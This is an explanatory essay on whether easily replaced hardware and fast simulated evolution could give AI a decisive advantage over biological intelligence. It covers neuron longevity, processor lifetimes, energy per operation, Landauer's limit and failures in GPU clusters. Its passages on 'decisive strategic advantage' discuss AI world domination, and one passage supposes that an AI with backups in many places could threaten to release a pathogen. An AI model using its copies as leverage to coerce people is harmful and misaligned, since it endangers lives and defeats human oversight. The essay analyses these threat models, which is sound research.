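# Whether replaceable hardware and fast simulated evolution could give AI a decisive advantage over biological intelligence

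## The claim and what would make an advantage decisive

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, so when a computer wears out, its owner can copy the program and its memory to another one. When an animal's brain dies, everything the animal learned is lost except what it passed on to others. A computer can also run a process of copying, variation and selection in far less time than living things take to produce a new generation. Some writers conclude from these two facts that machine intelligence must surpass biological intelligence, perhaps by a margin that people could never make up.

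Both facts are true within limits. Whether they would give AI a decisive advantage depends on questions the general claim leaves open, such as who makes the new computer and whether a design that wins in a simulation also works outside it.

### How proponents state the claim

The fullest recent statement comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is their term for a system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is their term for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They begin with the observation that people know an AI's complete code. The same AI can therefore run on any digital computer with enough power, an operator can slow it down or halt it, and a copy carries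 over its memory as well as its program. They list six advantages over biological intelligence:

- **Input and output speed.** Today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power lets a system reason faster, or follow more lines of reasoning at once.
- **Working memory and memorization.** Current systems already memorize large parts of the internet.
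- **Substrate independence.** A system can move to another computer, possibly even while it runs.
- **Lossless replication.** Operators can back up, restore, start and halt exact copies as they need them.
- **Sharing of experience.** Copies can exchange recordings of what they took in and did, and near-identical copies can pool the raw learning signal.

All six grow with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap to widen. They add that an AI can outlast its hardware, because moving to new hardware is relatively easy in many situations. They also expect AI societies to adapt faster than human ones. An operator could simulate or replay many lifetimes of experience, train one specialist on them, and launch as many copies as the work requires. They also list drawbacks of digital systems: analog computation might use less energy in principle, and a digital system has to convert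 signals whenever it deals with the physical world.

Hendrycks (2023) goes further on evolution, arguing in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that an AI could achieve in hours what might take biological evolution hundreds of thousands of years. The reasoning is that evolutionary change depends on the number of generations rather than years. A human generation takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of rearing and schooling, while an AI could copy its own code and edit the copy, perhaps thousands of times an hour. Hendrycks extrapolates the figure of hours from how fast a computer can change code and offers no measured case. In the paper's most detailed example of evolution outside biology, web browsers evolved over a few decades, and human programmers supplied the variation.

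The claim is older than either text. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten digital advantages, five of hardware and five of software, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. They include speed, easy editing, quick duplication and shared memory. Bostrom also wrote that brains tire within hours and decay within decades, while microprocessors do neither. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind need only the weaker premise that an AI can move to another processor before or after its current one fails. That premise holds even though processors break, but the AI then depends on a supply of new ones.

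Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, had already described how a digital mind could combine copying with selection. It could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test the copies over a long period and delete those that had not improved. Sotala also noted that the available hardware limits the number of copies, and that the time it takes to build computers limits how fast digital researchers could improve them.

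### Replacing the hardware

Substrate independence means that the same program and memory can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. This is possible because a digital computer stores both as numbers, and another machine can do the same arithmetic on them. The amount of arithmetic an AI needs determines which computers are powerful enough. Engineers measure that amount in FLOP and computing speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 0.3. Large AI systems do most of this arithmetic on accelerators, processors built for AI calculations, such as the graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

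Nobody knows how many FLOP per second a humanlike mind would need. The estimates Sotala collected in 2012 include 10<sup>11</sup> for a mind that may use any method that works, and 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> for a detailed emulation of a human brain. Almost any computer could run a mind at the low end of that range, but no single existing computer could run one at the high end.

Even where a suitable machine exists, recovery from a breakdown takes five steps: detect the fault, save the state, obtain a part, fit it, and resume. A failed machine cannot save its state, so operators store copies (checkpoints) at intervals and lose whatever the system did after the last one. Software can detect the fault, save the state and resume, but obtaining and fitting a part requires mines, factories, transport, and people or robots. Substrate independence does not speed up this physical work. Genewein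 and colleagues count this among the limits on any superintelligence, because moving matter takes time, energy and materials, and faster computation cannot make chip manufacturing arbitrarily fast.

They estimate that an operator who wanted about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher could probably have them within hours by taking computers away from other work, but that installing new computers would take weeks. Those weeks cover only installation and assume that the chips have already been made.

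### Simulating the generations

Natural selection needs three ingredients, which Hendrycks takes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals differ (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). DNA is one way to meet these conditions, and a computer program can meet them too. Hendrycks points to the Price equation, the general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it reads:

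Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures how closely having more of the trait is associated with leaving more copies. The second covers changes that occur during copying. The formula doesn't include years, which supports Hendrycks's point that a population with short generations can change quickly.

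Selection improves a trait only to the extent that the trait correlates with being copied. In simulated evolution, a programmer usually decides in advance what gets copied by writing a fitness function, the rule that scores the candidates. A billion generations can push the score very high, but whether they improve performance outside the computer depends on how well the score predicts that performance.

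The evolutionary process also has five steps: vary the candidates, score them, select the best, repeat, and then use the result in the world. A computer can do the first four quickly if it can calculate the score. Genewein and colleagues doubt that it always can. They warn that AI systems improving themselves might stall or degenerate unless the feedback on their work grows as fast as the work does, which they call the "Evaluation Problem". They add that somebody has to check new concepts against physical reality, which they call the "Embodied Bottleneck". Faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions, and organisms and weather are too complex to simulate precisely for long. Training a copy on many lifetimes of simulated experience has the same difficulty, although that is learning rather than selection.

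### The slowest step

Each of these chains runs only as fast as its slowest step. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites for computers with many processors, puts a number on this. If one speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor of n, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

In any series of steps, speeding up one step can save at most the time that step takes. Suppose a new machine part takes 90 days of computing and then 10 days of building and testing. A computer a million times faster cuts the 90 days to about eight seconds, but the whole job still takes a little over 10 days, so the gain is about tenfold. Another millionfold improvement would save less than eight seconds, so only faster building and testing could shorten the job much further.

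Stocks of spare parts and better thinking both soften this result. With a spare on the shelf, a repair may take minutes even if the factory needed months to make the part. But once parts fail faster than the factory delivers them, the factory sets the pace. Better thinking can reduce the number of slow steps. Genewein and colleagues expect that more capable systems may choose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments, though a physical bottleneck still limits how fast each one can go.

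### When a lead is decisive

A faster process gives a lead, but the lead can be temporary. Bostrom calls a lead that ends the contest a "decisive strategic advantage". Sotala (2018) quotes his definition in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, where it means technological and other advantages great enough for an AI to achieve "complete world domination". Sotala considers this too narrow for studying danger and adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough for an AI to cause a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more, even if it then loses.

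Later definitions stress duration. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns rivalry between states, requires the holder to be able to get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale asks whether an actor could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. pimpale also discusses the late 1940s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons. That lead was enormous, but the Soviet Union already had its own programme, helped by spies, and the monopoly soon ended.

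In a comparison between machine and biological intelligence, a decisive advantage can mean a lead so large and lasting that the other side cannot make it up, even with the tools it has. It need not mean world domination. Those tools change over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a very advanced AI system might be decisive against rivals who have only current AI, but not against rivals slightly behind. It adds that present security cannot stop states from stealing models, and such theft would shorten any lead.

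Others think a short lead could be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considers it plausible that a lead of months could be decisive if AI progress became explosive, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. The two sides disagree about how fast the leader would improve relative to the time followers would need to copy its improvements. Fast hardware replacement and fast simulated evolution matter here only if they speed up the leader's improvement and followers cannot adopt them too.

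### Two tests

This definition suggests asking of any concrete case whether the process runs without people and whether people using the same tools could catch up. If technicians fit the parts, or engineers write the fitness function and build the winning design, people and machines achieve the speed together, and the people can stop contributing. If a biologist can run the same simulation as an AI, its speed is an advantage only over biologists who lack a computer.

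Whether AI can work without people and whether it can outperform them are questions that can have different answers. A fully automatic factory would run without people, but people who owned a similar factory could match its output. Conversely, an AI might design things that no human team could, even one with excellent software, and still need people to build them.

Much writing on the subject compares AI with unaided humans, setting a brain against a data centre or human genes against editable code. Genewein and colleagues recognise that better technology makes people more capable, so the human standard keeps moving. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence by building one and using it. They therefore set a fixed standard, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the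 technology of 2010, and must take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A system could meet that standard without outperforming present-day experts who have their own AI.

They also consider a stricter definition, under which a system counts as superintelligent once it performs almost as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They set it aside for their purposes, partly because it could be much harder to meet. The stricter definition is more useful for judging whether an advantage is decisive, because it depends on whether people still add anything to the system's performance.

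A chess match shows how easily the two comparisons can be confused. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group thread about Bostrom's book, one reader proposed that an AI's realistic opponent is a human who works with a narrower AI. Another replied that the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, playing with the chess program Rybka, had recently lost to Stockfish by 3.5 to 0.5. But Rybka was older and weaker, rated about 3050 to Stockfish's 3290. The match showed that a strong human could not make up for a weaker program. To learn whether the human was a handicap, the organizers would have had to give Naroditsky Stockfish as well.

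However, people do not always have access to equal tools. They benefit from an AI only while it does what they ask, and they are more fragile than machines. An AI with backups in many places could threaten to release a pathogen, and people could not credibly make the same threat in return.

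## A human brain and an AI processor compared: repair, speed, energy and heat

People are more fragile than an AI with backups, but a human brain usually lasts far longer than an AI processor stays in service. It can work for 80 years or more, mostly with the cells it had at birth. A processor cannot rebuild any part of itself, but its owner can replace it. Processors send signals much faster than nerves do, but they use more power. A single current accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a whole brain.

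### How a brain lasts for decades

The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the average human brain has 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and that 16 billion of them are in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It also compares studies of ageing, some of which found no fall in the number of cortical neurons with age, while another found a loss of about 10%.

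Most of these neurons are as old as the person. Nuclear bomb tests during the Cold War sharply raised the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the air, and the level has fallen ever since. A cell builds its DNA from the carbon available when it forms, so the carbon-14 in the DNA shows when the cell was born. Ernst and Frisén (2015) explain in *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans* that this method dates cortical neurons to the person's early development, even in people who have had a stroke. However, they report that one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, replaces most of its neurons during life, and that the striatum, which helps control movement, gains some new ones. Researchers have since disputed how many new neurons the adult hippocampus makes.

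Most of the material inside these old cells is new. In *Derailed protein turnover in the aging mammalian brain*, Rao, Upadhyay and Savas (2024) fed mice chow containing a heavy form of nitrogen for three months. Proteins made during that time were heavier than older ones, so the researchers could tell them apart by mass. At the end, about 8% of the protein pool in the cortex was still old, compared with 7% in the heart and less than 1% in the liver. Human neurons in a laboratory dish also replace their proteins quickly. Half-lives in *Proteome Dynamics in iPSC-Derived Human Dopaminergic Neurons* ranged from one day to more than 20 days, with a median of 97 hours.

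A neuron cannot discard its DNA in the same way, so it has to repair it. According to *Proteins Associated with Neurodegenerative Diseases*, a mammalian cell has tens of thousands of breaks a day in one of DNA's two strands and dozens in both. *Brain somatic mutations in Alzheimer’s disease* gives an estimate of up to a billion repairs in one neuron's lifetime. The two figures are consistent, since 30,000 repairs a day for 80 years would total nearly 900 million. Neurons repair some parts of their DNA more than others. Experiments reviewed in *Transcription‐coupled repair* found signs of repair at 90% of the large control regions that give a neuron its identity, but at only 25% of ordinary control regions.

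Neurons do not repair all the damage to their DNA. Some repair routes work only when a cell copies its DNA to divide, which mature neurons do not do. *How do neurons live long and healthy?* (Ihara, Rasli and Katsuyama, 2025) reviews evidence that mutations accumulate in human neurons from infancy to the age of 82. Even ordinary use damages DNA. Fifteen minutes of light in the eyes increased double-strand breaks in the visual cortex. Most organs destroy defective cells and grow new ones, but the brain can replace few neurons, and Ihara and colleagues think that abnormal neurons probably stay in place for life.

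Other parts of the cell wear out too. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own DNA, and *Mitochondrial DNA Instability and Neuroinflammation* notes that a neuron cannot dilute damaged mitochondria by dividing. *Synaptic proteins that aggregate and degrade slower with aging accumulate in microglia* found that neurons break down proteins more slowly in old mice than in young ones.

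### Mouse neurons that outlived mice

Neurons might die in old age because of some limit of their own, or because the body around them fails. Magrassi, Leto and Rossi (2013), in *Lifespan of neurons is uncoupled from organismal lifespan*, tested this by moving mouse cells into rats, which live longer. They took immature cells from the cerebellum of mouse embryos, a region that helps to control movement, and injected about 50,000 of them into the same region of each unborn rat. *Separate lives* (Dambrot, 2013) reports that 69 rats were born alive, and that the researchers let 59 of them live until they were within about two days of death.

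The mouse cells grew into mature neurons, and some survived for up to three years, about twice the average lifespan of the mice they came from. The cells also aged more slowly than they would have in a mouse. Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum, gradually lose the tiny outgrowths on which they receive signals. The transplanted ones lost them at the same pace as the rat's own cells.

The result suggests that their surroundings, not a built-in clock, had limited these neurons' lifespan. Judith Campisi, a biologist not involved in the work, drew the same conclusion in comments to Richards for *Neurons Live Longer in New Brains*. The article also mentions that the transplanted neurons showed signs of reduced function. Another outside biologist, Gilbert Bernier, suggested that mice may lose Purkinje cells because of other neurons or inflammation (Medical Xpress, 2013). If so, the transplanted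 cells might live longer in a rat's brain simply because it lacks something that kills them in a mouse's.

Magrassi extrapolates that human neurons could survive to the age of 160 if nothing specific injures them. That goes far beyond the experiment, which followed cells from one brain region in two short-lived species, and only until the rat died. The researchers showed that a neuron can outlast the normal lifespan of its species, but they transplanted embryonic cells that had not yet learned anything, so they did not transfer a memory from one animal to another.

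### What surgeons can and cannot replace

No surgeon can yet replace a lost piece of cortex and restore what it did. Surgeons have made more progress against Parkinson's disease, partly because treating it requires replacing only one kind of cell. The disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs for normal movement. A team at Kyoto University made replacements from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are mature cells reprogrammed so that they can become any type of cell.

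The team implanted about four to eleven million immature dopamine neurons in each of seven patients. *A new dawn for Parkinson’s disease* reports no serious harm from the grafts in 24 months, and improvement in four of the six patients whom doctors assessed for benefit. The evidence that the cells caused the improvement is still weak. According to the team's own account in *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*, every patient received the cells and knew it, so nobody can rule out a placebo effect. The patients also took a drug for 15 months to stop their immune systems from attacking the graft.

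Japan gave the treatment conditional approval in March 2026. Surgeons at Kyoto University Hospital performed the first transplant under that approval in October, according to an AFP report in Georgia Asian Times, *First Parkinson's patient receives pioneering stem cell treatment in Japan* (2026). The patient, a woman in her fifties, had returned to work by the end of the month, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. The manufacturer plans to treat a few dozen people by 2029. Such grafts may last a long time. *Postmortem Studies of Fetal Grafts in Parkinson's Disease* describes a case in which pathologists found live neurons in a patient's brain 24 years after an older type of transplant, which used cells from fetuses.

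Cortex is much harder to replace than a supply of dopamine. Its neurons lie in layers that signals pass through in a set order, so a graft needs the right cells in the right places as well as a blood supply. *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue* (Quezada, Ward and colleagues, 2023) notes that transplants into the cortex have not yet given the host any useful function, probably because they lack these features. However, scientists have put lab-grown human brain tissue into rodents, and in some transplant studies the new neurons formed connections with the host's, as *Age-dependent integration of cortical progenitors transplanted at CSF-neurogenic niche interface* describes.

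The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, is funding an attempt to solve this problem through a programme called Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT), launched in July 2025. ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* names Sophrosyne Biosciences as the team's leader. The team has five years to grow cortical tissue from adult cells and show that it can connect with an adult brain. A related programme covers other brain regions, including the hippocampus and cerebellum. ARPA-H's *BRAINS Exploratory Topic* says that proposals for this programme are still under review and that its early work will use non-human tissue.

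Success would let people replace failing parts of the brain. But the new tissue would not contain the memories or skills lost with the old tissue, so the patient would have to learn them again.

### Swapping a processor

A processor has no equivalent of protein replacement or DNA repair. Heat and electric current slowly damage its transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing, and nothing on the chip makes new ones. Manufacturers can include spare circuits, and software can avoid a faulty section, but both methods rely on a limited supply of working circuits. Once that supply runs out, somebody has to remove the processor.

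AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, but measured lifetimes are scarce. Company accounts give similar figures. In 2023, for example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lengthened the period over which it writes off servers from four years to six. These periods are also estimates, and they depend partly on technical progress, because an owner may retire a working accelerator when a newer one does the same job with less electricity. Large clusters give more direct evidence of wear, since some of their processors fail in any ordinary week.

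If each processor lasts five to seven years, an AI that ran for 80 years would go through 11 to 16 processors for every one it needed at a time. Each replacement could be quick. If the AI is a neural network with a trillion weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, and each weight takes up two bytes, the network fills two terabytes. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second could copy it to a new machine in 40 seconds, whereas no existing or planned brain surgery could move a person's memories this way.

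The brain is more independent than an AI because its neurons rebuild themselves from food and oxygen, while an AI still depends on a supply of new processors.

### Speed and distance

Brains and chips both represent information mostly as voltages. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) notes that different particles carry it: electrons in a chip, and ions and chemical transmitters in a brain. A nerve impulse advances as tiny channels in the cell's membrane open one after another and let ions through. It moves at about 1 metre per second in thin fibres and up to about 100 in thick fibres insulated with myelin, a fatty substance. Light in an optical cable travels at about 200 million metres per second, two million times as fast as the fastest of these impulses.

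Switching rates differ by a similar factor. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and its average rate is far lower. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a calculation that an average above 3.1 impulses per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain consumes. An accelerator's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, ticks about two billion times a second.

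How much faster a machine thinks than a person depends on the task. These ratios do not mean that it thinks millions of times faster, because each clock tick accomplishes very little and billions of neurons work at once. Sandberg's example of a large gain is sorting a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. His example of a much smaller gain is a network that learned to recognize objects in a week, while a baby needs many months longer.

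Distance reduces the advantage because signals take longer to cross a larger machine. A signal moving at speed v takes time t = d/v to travel a distance d. The delays below assume that signals travel at 100 metres per second in nerves and 200 million metres per second in cables, and that the processor's clock ticks two billion times a second.

| System | Distance | One-way delay | Clock ticks during the delay |
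|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 15 cm | 1.5 milliseconds | n/a |
| Computer hall | 300 m | 1.5 microseconds | 3,000 |
| Machine the size of a small country | 300 km | 1.5 milliseconds | 3 million |
| Machine with parts on opposite sides of the Earth | 20,000 km | 0.1 seconds | 200 million |

A machine 300 kilometres across therefore has the same internal delay as a brain, and real networks add more time at every switch. The delay is a greater handicap for the machine, because each processor could have done three million steps of work before the message arrived. Designers therefore give distant parts separate jobs and have them exchange results only occasionally. Copies on several continents would protect an AI against a local disaster, but they could not work together step by step as fast as processors in one building.

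### Energy per operation

Nvidia introduced an accelerator called the B200 in 2024. It can do about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and it draws up to about 1,000 watts, or 1,000 joules per second. The energy per operation is therefore:

1,000 / (2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per FLOP

Sandberg's example in 2016 was Nvidia's Titan X, which needed about 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> joules per operation. The B200 needs about 90 times less, although part of that gain comes from shorter, less precise numbers. In practice both chips use more energy per operation than these figures, because they rarely reach their top speed and memory, networks and cooling use energy too.

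One candidate for the brain's equivalent of a FLOP is the passing of a signal across a synapse, the junction between two neurons, though no brain operation matches a FLOP exactly. Sandberg reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier in which each transmission uses 10<sup>−14</sup> joules and each nerve impulse 10<sup>−10</sup>. At 10<sup>15</sup> transmissions and 10<sup>11</sup> impulses a second, each process uses 10 watts, and the total of 20 watts matches the brain's power consumption. If one transmission is equivalent to one FLOP, the brain uses about 44 times less energy per operation than the B200.

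But nobody knows whether a transmission does the work of one FLOP, or of a thousand, or of almost none. Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. At 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per FLOP, B200s would need very different amounts of power to match them:

| Operations per second | Origin of the estimate | Power on B200s |
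|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | Ralph Merkle's lower figure, from the brain's energy supply | 4.4 watts |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | Merkle's upper figure | 4.4 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | Median of a collection of published estimates | 440 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Sandberg's deliberately cautious range, lower end | 4.4 gigawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | The same range, upper end | 4.4 terawatts |

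The lowest of these is less than the brain's 20 watts, and the highest is more than the world's average electricity output. The brain is more efficient than the accelerator if it does the equivalent of more than about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and less efficient if it does fewer.

Most of the spread comes from different opinions about how much detail matters. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard description of how currents flow through a nerve cell, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate one small piece of a neuron for a millisecond. That is 1.2 million FLOP per second. Sandberg allows 100 billion neurons with about 8,000 synapses each. If every synapse needs its own simulation, the total is:

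10<sup>11</sup> × 8,000 × 1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second

A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs only 13 FLOP per millisecond. Applying it once per neuron, rather than once per synapse, gives 10<sup>11</sup> × 13,000, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The two estimates for the same brain differ almost a millionfold. Other estimates, which count the proteins inside neurons, are higher still.

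This range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion about energy. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that engineers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. In reply, Sandberg calculated that Krauss's argument implied about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at the efficiency of the average computer of the time. B200s would need about 180 megawatts to perform the same number of operations, less than a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

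Sandberg also objects, more generally, that an AI need not imitate neurons at all. A program that sorts a list does not simulate a person sorting one, and it uses far less energy. Human intelligence can run on 20 watts, but a machine that works differently could need less. Energy still matters for building very many machines, but these figures give no reason to think that it rules out a machine with human abilities.

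### Landauer's limit and the problem of heat

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information, must release a minimum amount of heat. One can derive this minimum by imagining a box that holds a single gas molecule and has a partition in the middle. The molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, whichever side it started on.

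The operator removes the partition, so that the molecule can move through the whole volume V, and then slowly pushes it into the left half with a piston. A single molecule at temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT/v when it occupies a volume v. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The work needed is the pressure added up over the change in volume:

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln V − kT ln (V/2) = kT ln 2

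The molecule's energy depends only on temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. The second law of thermodynamics gives the same answer for any other device. A bit with two equally likely values has an entropy of k ln 2, and a bit with one known value has none. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that is:

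1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules

At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Sandberg's paper uses 1.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, which is too low. With the correct value, the brain's 20 watts could power at most 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second, so the brain cannot perform 10<sup>22</sup> or more operations a second if each one erases a bit. The highest estimates describe what a digital simulation of the brain might need, not what the brain itself does.

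The brain may be far below this ceiling. Sandberg also cites a study of a simple neuron model in which each impulse loses about one bit of information. At roughly 10<sup>11</sup> impulses a second, Landauer's minimum would be about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> watts, tens of billions of times less than the brain uses.

For each FLOP, the B200 uses about 150 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This figure overstates the gap, because a single multiplication erases many bits inside the circuit. If it erases 1,000, the B200 still uses about 150,000 times the minimum. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but correcting errors would still use energy.

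Heat removal limits chip design long before Landauer's limit does. If each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, Landauer's limit sets the minimum power for a B200's computation at about 7 milliwatts. The chip actually produces 1,000 watts of heat on about 16 square centimetres of silicon, several times as much per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10 degrees requires a flow of about 1.4 litres a minute. If the flow stops, the chip must slow down or switch off.

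Running a chip faster increases its power use and heat output. The power its switches use is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance they charge, V the voltage and f the clock rate. A higher clock rate usually needs a higher voltage, so power grows faster than speed. Packing chips closely in three dimensions would shorten the delays between them but trap heat. Doubling every dimension of a block of chips gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so each square centimetre of surface has to shed twice as much heat.

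Brains face the same kind of limit on a smaller scale. Between 750 and 1,000 millilitres of blood pass through the brain each minute, and the brain's 20 watts of heat warm that blood by about 0.3 to 0.4 degrees. Sandberg considers the margin fairly tight, because the blood is already at body temperature when it arrives. Evolution has kept the brain's power low, partly by keeping most neurons quiet. According to Sandberg, the brain cannot sustain more than 1% of its neurons firing at once.

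### Exact copies and mortal hardware

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but their processors are easy to replace because the same model can run on different hardware. He calls this property substrate independence, and describes a model that has it as immortal. The alternative is low-power analogue hardware, which computes with continuous currents or voltages and uses the quirks of each device. Hinton calls this computation mortal because what the device has learned is lost when the device fails.

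A small calculation shows why. Suppose that an analogue component with the setting w should multiply its input x by w, but a slight manufacturing error e makes it multiply by w(1 + e). A network adds up many such products:

output = Σ w<sub>i</sub>(1 + e<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>

Learning adjusts the settings until the output is right on that particular device, so it compensates for the device's errors without anyone having to know them. On another device the errors are different, say e′<sub>i</sub>, and the same settings give an output that is off by Σ w<sub>i</sub>(e′<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>. In a large network these deviations can accumulate from layer to layer until the result is useless. A digital circuit prevents this by treating one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and by restoring every signal to its proper level at each step. This takes energy, because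 the two levels have to be far enough apart to keep noise from turning one into the other.

Identical hardware also lets copies learn together. If n copies of a network study different data and each works out a change Δw to the same weight, an operator can give all of them the average:

new w = old w + (Δw<sub>1</sub> + … + Δw<sub>n</sub>)/n

This works only because a weight has the same effect in every copy. Analogue devices and people have to learn from one another by imitation. Sandberg mentions an estimate that conscious thought handles 40 bits a second or less. At that rate, passing on the two terabytes of the trillion-weight network would take more than 12,000 years. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, however, because another estimate he cites suggests that a person may learn only about a billion bits in a lifetime, which would take about ten months to pass on.

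Hinton is clearly right about copying, but the energy saving is less certain. The case for it rests on the brain as the example of what mortal hardware can do, and the brain is more efficient than a B200 only if its computing power is above 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. Most estimates are above this break-even point, so the saving is probably real, but its size is unknown. Engineers have not yet achieved it at scale. Hinton notes that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, scales better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

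Lavdevant and colleagues argue that exactness takes energy, because engineers lose efficiency whenever they force a physical system to carry out an idealized mathematical operation that does not come naturally to it. They also cite a finding that the human cortex uses about 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation, so better arithmetic circuits alone would not match the brain's efficiency. According to Sandberg, digital chips that do only one kind of calculation offer a compromise, since they can cut energy use by a factor of ten to a hundred while remaining copyable.

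People have mortal hardware and cannot switch to the replaceable kind. Lavdevant and colleagues deny that a brain is hardware running software at all. Philosophers dispute whether a digital copy could keep everything that matters about a person. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) set out the view that very different physical systems can have the same mental capacities, along with the objection that complex functions such as consciousness may depend on fine physical detail. An AI that began as a digital program avoids this problem because it can move to a new processor without being translated from living tissue.

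## Failure and replacement in a cluster of 100,000 AI processors

A single AI processor can run for years without failing, but companies train their largest models on 100,000 or more at once. In a cluster that size, something probably fails at least once an hour. Software can now detect most of these failures and resume work within minutes, but people still do nearly all the physical repairs.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* why the usual method of recovering from failures becomes too slow at this scale. They also tested a faster method on 98,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs in four data-centre buildings.

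### Why one failure stops every processor

During training, the GPUs pool what they learn, as identical copies of a network can. In each step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's cluster, they add up the weight changes each has calculated (its gradient) and all apply the same update. If one GPU breaks, the sum is incomplete, so under the usual method, synchronous training, all the others stop and go back to the last checkpoint.

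Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, and they found that a full restart takes up to 10. The share of time left for useful work is:

(18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

The same method works well on 32,000 GPUs, where Meta loses only 3% to 5% of its time. A larger cluster has more parts that can fail and takes longer to restart. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs takes 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 takes about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes because the machines have to prepare data and compile programs again.

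Finding a replacement GPU can delay a job by up to five minutes if the job releases all its machines and requests a new set. Meta avoids most of this delay by keeping a few GPUs on standby.

The 44% does not include work that the cluster has to repeat because it came after the last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss, but saving them takes time too. If each save stops the cluster for a time δ, saves are τ apart and failures are M apart, the share of time lost is roughly:

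δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the time lost to failures, each of which destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when τ = √(2δM). If a save took 10 seconds and failures came every 18 minutes, the best interval would be √(2 × 10 × 1,080), or about 147 seconds, and the cluster would lose about 14% of its time.

Meta's new system seldom needs the checkpoints in permanent storage, so it writes one only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A synchronous cluster on that schedule would make very little progress, because it would have only eight useful minutes between failures and would usually fail before the next save.

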